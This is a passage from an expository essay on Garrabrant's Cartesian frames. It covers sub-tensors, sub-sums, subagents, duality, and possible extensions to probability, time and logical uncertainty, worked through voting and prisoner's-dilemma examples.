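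If the worlds record only the number and the reply, the AI can observe whether the number is prime, because it has every conditional option. It can't if the worlds also record the temperature, because a conditional option would have to lead to exactly the same world as "always say prime" whenever the number is prime. Those worlds differ, since the AI stays cool when it always says "prime" and gets hot when it works out the answer. Adding detail to the worlds can therefore remove an observation, even though the AI and its abilities are the same.

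### Sub-tensors

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* ends by proposing sub-tensors for teams that face fewer states than the tensor allows. A sub-tensor keeps all the points of A ⊗ B but only a subset Z of its states. To prevent Z from being too small, Garrabrant requires that each member's frame can be recovered from the team's. To recover A, we treat B's choice as part of the environment. This gives a matrix with the points of A and a state for each pair (b, z), whose entry at a and (b, z) is the team's entry at (a, b) and z. This matrix must be equivalent to A, and the corresponding matrix for B must be equivalent to B.

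Majority rule meets this condition. Let Z contain "both needed" and "one is enough". If we move Kate's vote back into the environment, each state gives two columns for Jack. "Both needed" gives one where his vote decides and one where there is no party whatever he votes. "One is enough" gives one where there is a party whatever he votes and one where his vote decides. These are exactly the columns of his coarse frame, and by symmetry the same holds for Kate.

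The condition leaves many other possibilities, however. The six states have 64 subsets, and 40 of them give sub-tensors. They don't all agree about the team's power:

| states kept | can the team ensure a party? | can it prevent one? |
|---|---|---|
| both needed, one is enough | yes | yes |
| Jack decides, Kate decides | yes | yes |
| both needed, always | yes | no |
| one is enough, never | no | yes |
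| all six | no | no |

So the right team is among the sub-tensors, but we can't tell which one it is without knowing the voting rule or going back to the detailed worlds, where the tensor gives the right team directly. Sub-tensors also don't help when the tensor has no states to choose from, as happens when two agents control the same fact.

Sums can have unwanted states too, even when the worlds don't change. In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma, and the worlds are Alice's payoffs. She gets 2 if both cooperate, 0 if only she does, 3 if only Bob does, and 1 if neither does. The sum of "Alice committed to cooperating" and "Alice committed to defecting" has four states.

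| Alice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob can't see Alice's move, so he can't follow the last two policies. A sub-sum deletes such states, subject to a similar condition that it must preserve both original frames. Here 7 of the 16 sets of states qualify, including the ordinary game. If Bob could see Alice's move, the full sum would be correct.

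### What the frames add

Garrabrant adds notions that the Chu literature did not have, including controllable and observable facts and a relation between an agent and its parts. Garrabrant and colleagues call A a subagent of B if every Chu map from A to ⊥ factors through B, meaning that it is a Chu map from A to B followed by one from B to ⊥. Chu maps from a frame to ⊥ correspond to the frame's states, which are the environments its agent could face. Every environment of A must therefore come from an environment of B, together with a way for A to act through B. For example, Jack is a subagent of the team of Jack and Kate. Each state of his frame consists of a vote by Kate, which determines how his own vote becomes a choice by the team, and a vote by Luke, who is the team's environment. An agent that commits to choosing from only some of its options is also a subagent of its former self. Every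 subagent can be obtained by repeated steps of these two kinds, joining a team or making a commitment.

### Choice and uncertainty

If the environment's states represent what the agent doesn't know, the dual swaps choice with uncertainty, which Garrabrant admits may be odd. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes this as turning the question "What will I do?" into "What game am I playing?" If we add probabilities, the dual also swaps mixed strategies, in which an agent chooses at random, with beliefs about an uncertain environment.

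Theorems stay true under the exchange, but what they are about can change. The dual of "the agent can ensure S" is that some column lies in S. If the environment is another player, this means the player can ensure S. If the columns represent ignorance, it means only that, for all the agent knows, S will happen whatever the agent does. In the umbrella example with a meteor, the meteor's column has this form, and it is an option in the dual frame even though nobody can bring about the meteor.

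Some of Garrabrant's additions restore the difference between agent and environment. His definition of a subagent uses maps into ⊥, and dualizing it gives a separate relation, in which A is a sub-environment of B if B* is a subagent of A*. A member of a team satisfies both definitions. If Jack and Kate form a team, Jack's environment consists of Kate and Luke, and the team's environment is Luke, who is a subagent of Kate and Luke together. But Alice committed to cooperating is only a subagent of Alice, not a sub-environment. Her commitment doesn't change Bob's options but removes one of the moves he might face, so the old environment is not a subagent of the new one.

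### Probabilities and other base categories

Frames can't express random choice, and this affects what agents can guarantee. Suppose an agent wants the world 1 and faces the 2×2 identity matrix over {0, 1}. Neither option guarantees 1, because each row contains a 0, and no fixed state of the environment rules 1 out, because each column contains a 1. If the agent picks a row uniformly at random, it gets 1 with probability 1/2 in either state. An environment that picks a column the same way can limit the agent to that probability.

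Garrabrant and colleagues list probability, the categorical foundations and the link to linear logic as future work. Chu's theorem suggests how the three could fit together. We can replace sets with convex sets, whose elements can be mixed in any proportions, and use maps that preserve mixtures. These form a closed symmetric monoidal category with pullbacks. The chosen object can be the set of probability distributions over W. Points can then be mixed strategies, states can be beliefs about the environment, and each entry is a distribution over worlds.

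The result is again star-autonomous, so it has a dual, a tensor and an internal hom without further proof. If two agents each choose from finitely many options, the points of their tensor are the probability distributions over pairs of options. These include correlated choices, such as using one coin flip to decide both choices, which fits the interpretation of the tensor as the two agents acting as a team.

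Sets of mixed strategies are infinite, but Garrabrant has mostly had finite frames in mind. Ramana Kumar, who was formalizing the theory for a computer proof checker, asked him whether finite frames would be enough. Garrabrant thought little would be lost by using only finite frames, but that a later version with probabilistic strategies might need infinite sets, together with continuity and compactness.

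Continuity could also weaken the rule that an agent can't control what it observes. The proof uses a policy of doing the opposite of whatever the agent observes, which leads to a contradiction. But if the agent observes the probability q that it will go to a party, and its policy is to go with probability 1 − q, the policy is consistent when q = 1/2. More generally, every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself leaves some value unchanged. Garrabrant suggests that restricting conditional policies to continuous functions, or a similar class, might let the theory include game theory in which two players each know the other's probabilistic strategy.

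Other base categories could also help account for time. For frames, Hefford and Wilson's operation ◁ ("and then") needs a way to combine two worlds into one, such as joining two histories end to end. But an option of A ◁ B is a pair (a, b), so the agent can't make its second choice depend on what happened first.

Garrabrant's own example of time needs such dependence. Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second, and Yosef chooses the third after seeing hers. For the third digit, Yosef can choose 0, choose 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it, so he has 2 × 4 = 8 options. Without seeing Zoe's digit, he would have only four. Garrabrant represents the passage of time by moving Yosef's first choice into the environment. In the new frame, Yosef no longer controls the first digit, but he can observe the second. Repeating this step gives a sequence of frames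 in which the agent never gains control or loses observations.

Adding probabilities or time to Cartesian frames would not deal with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of π. A frame starts from a set of possible worlds, and that digit is the same in all of them. Garrabrant considers it a major open problem to extend the theory to such cases.
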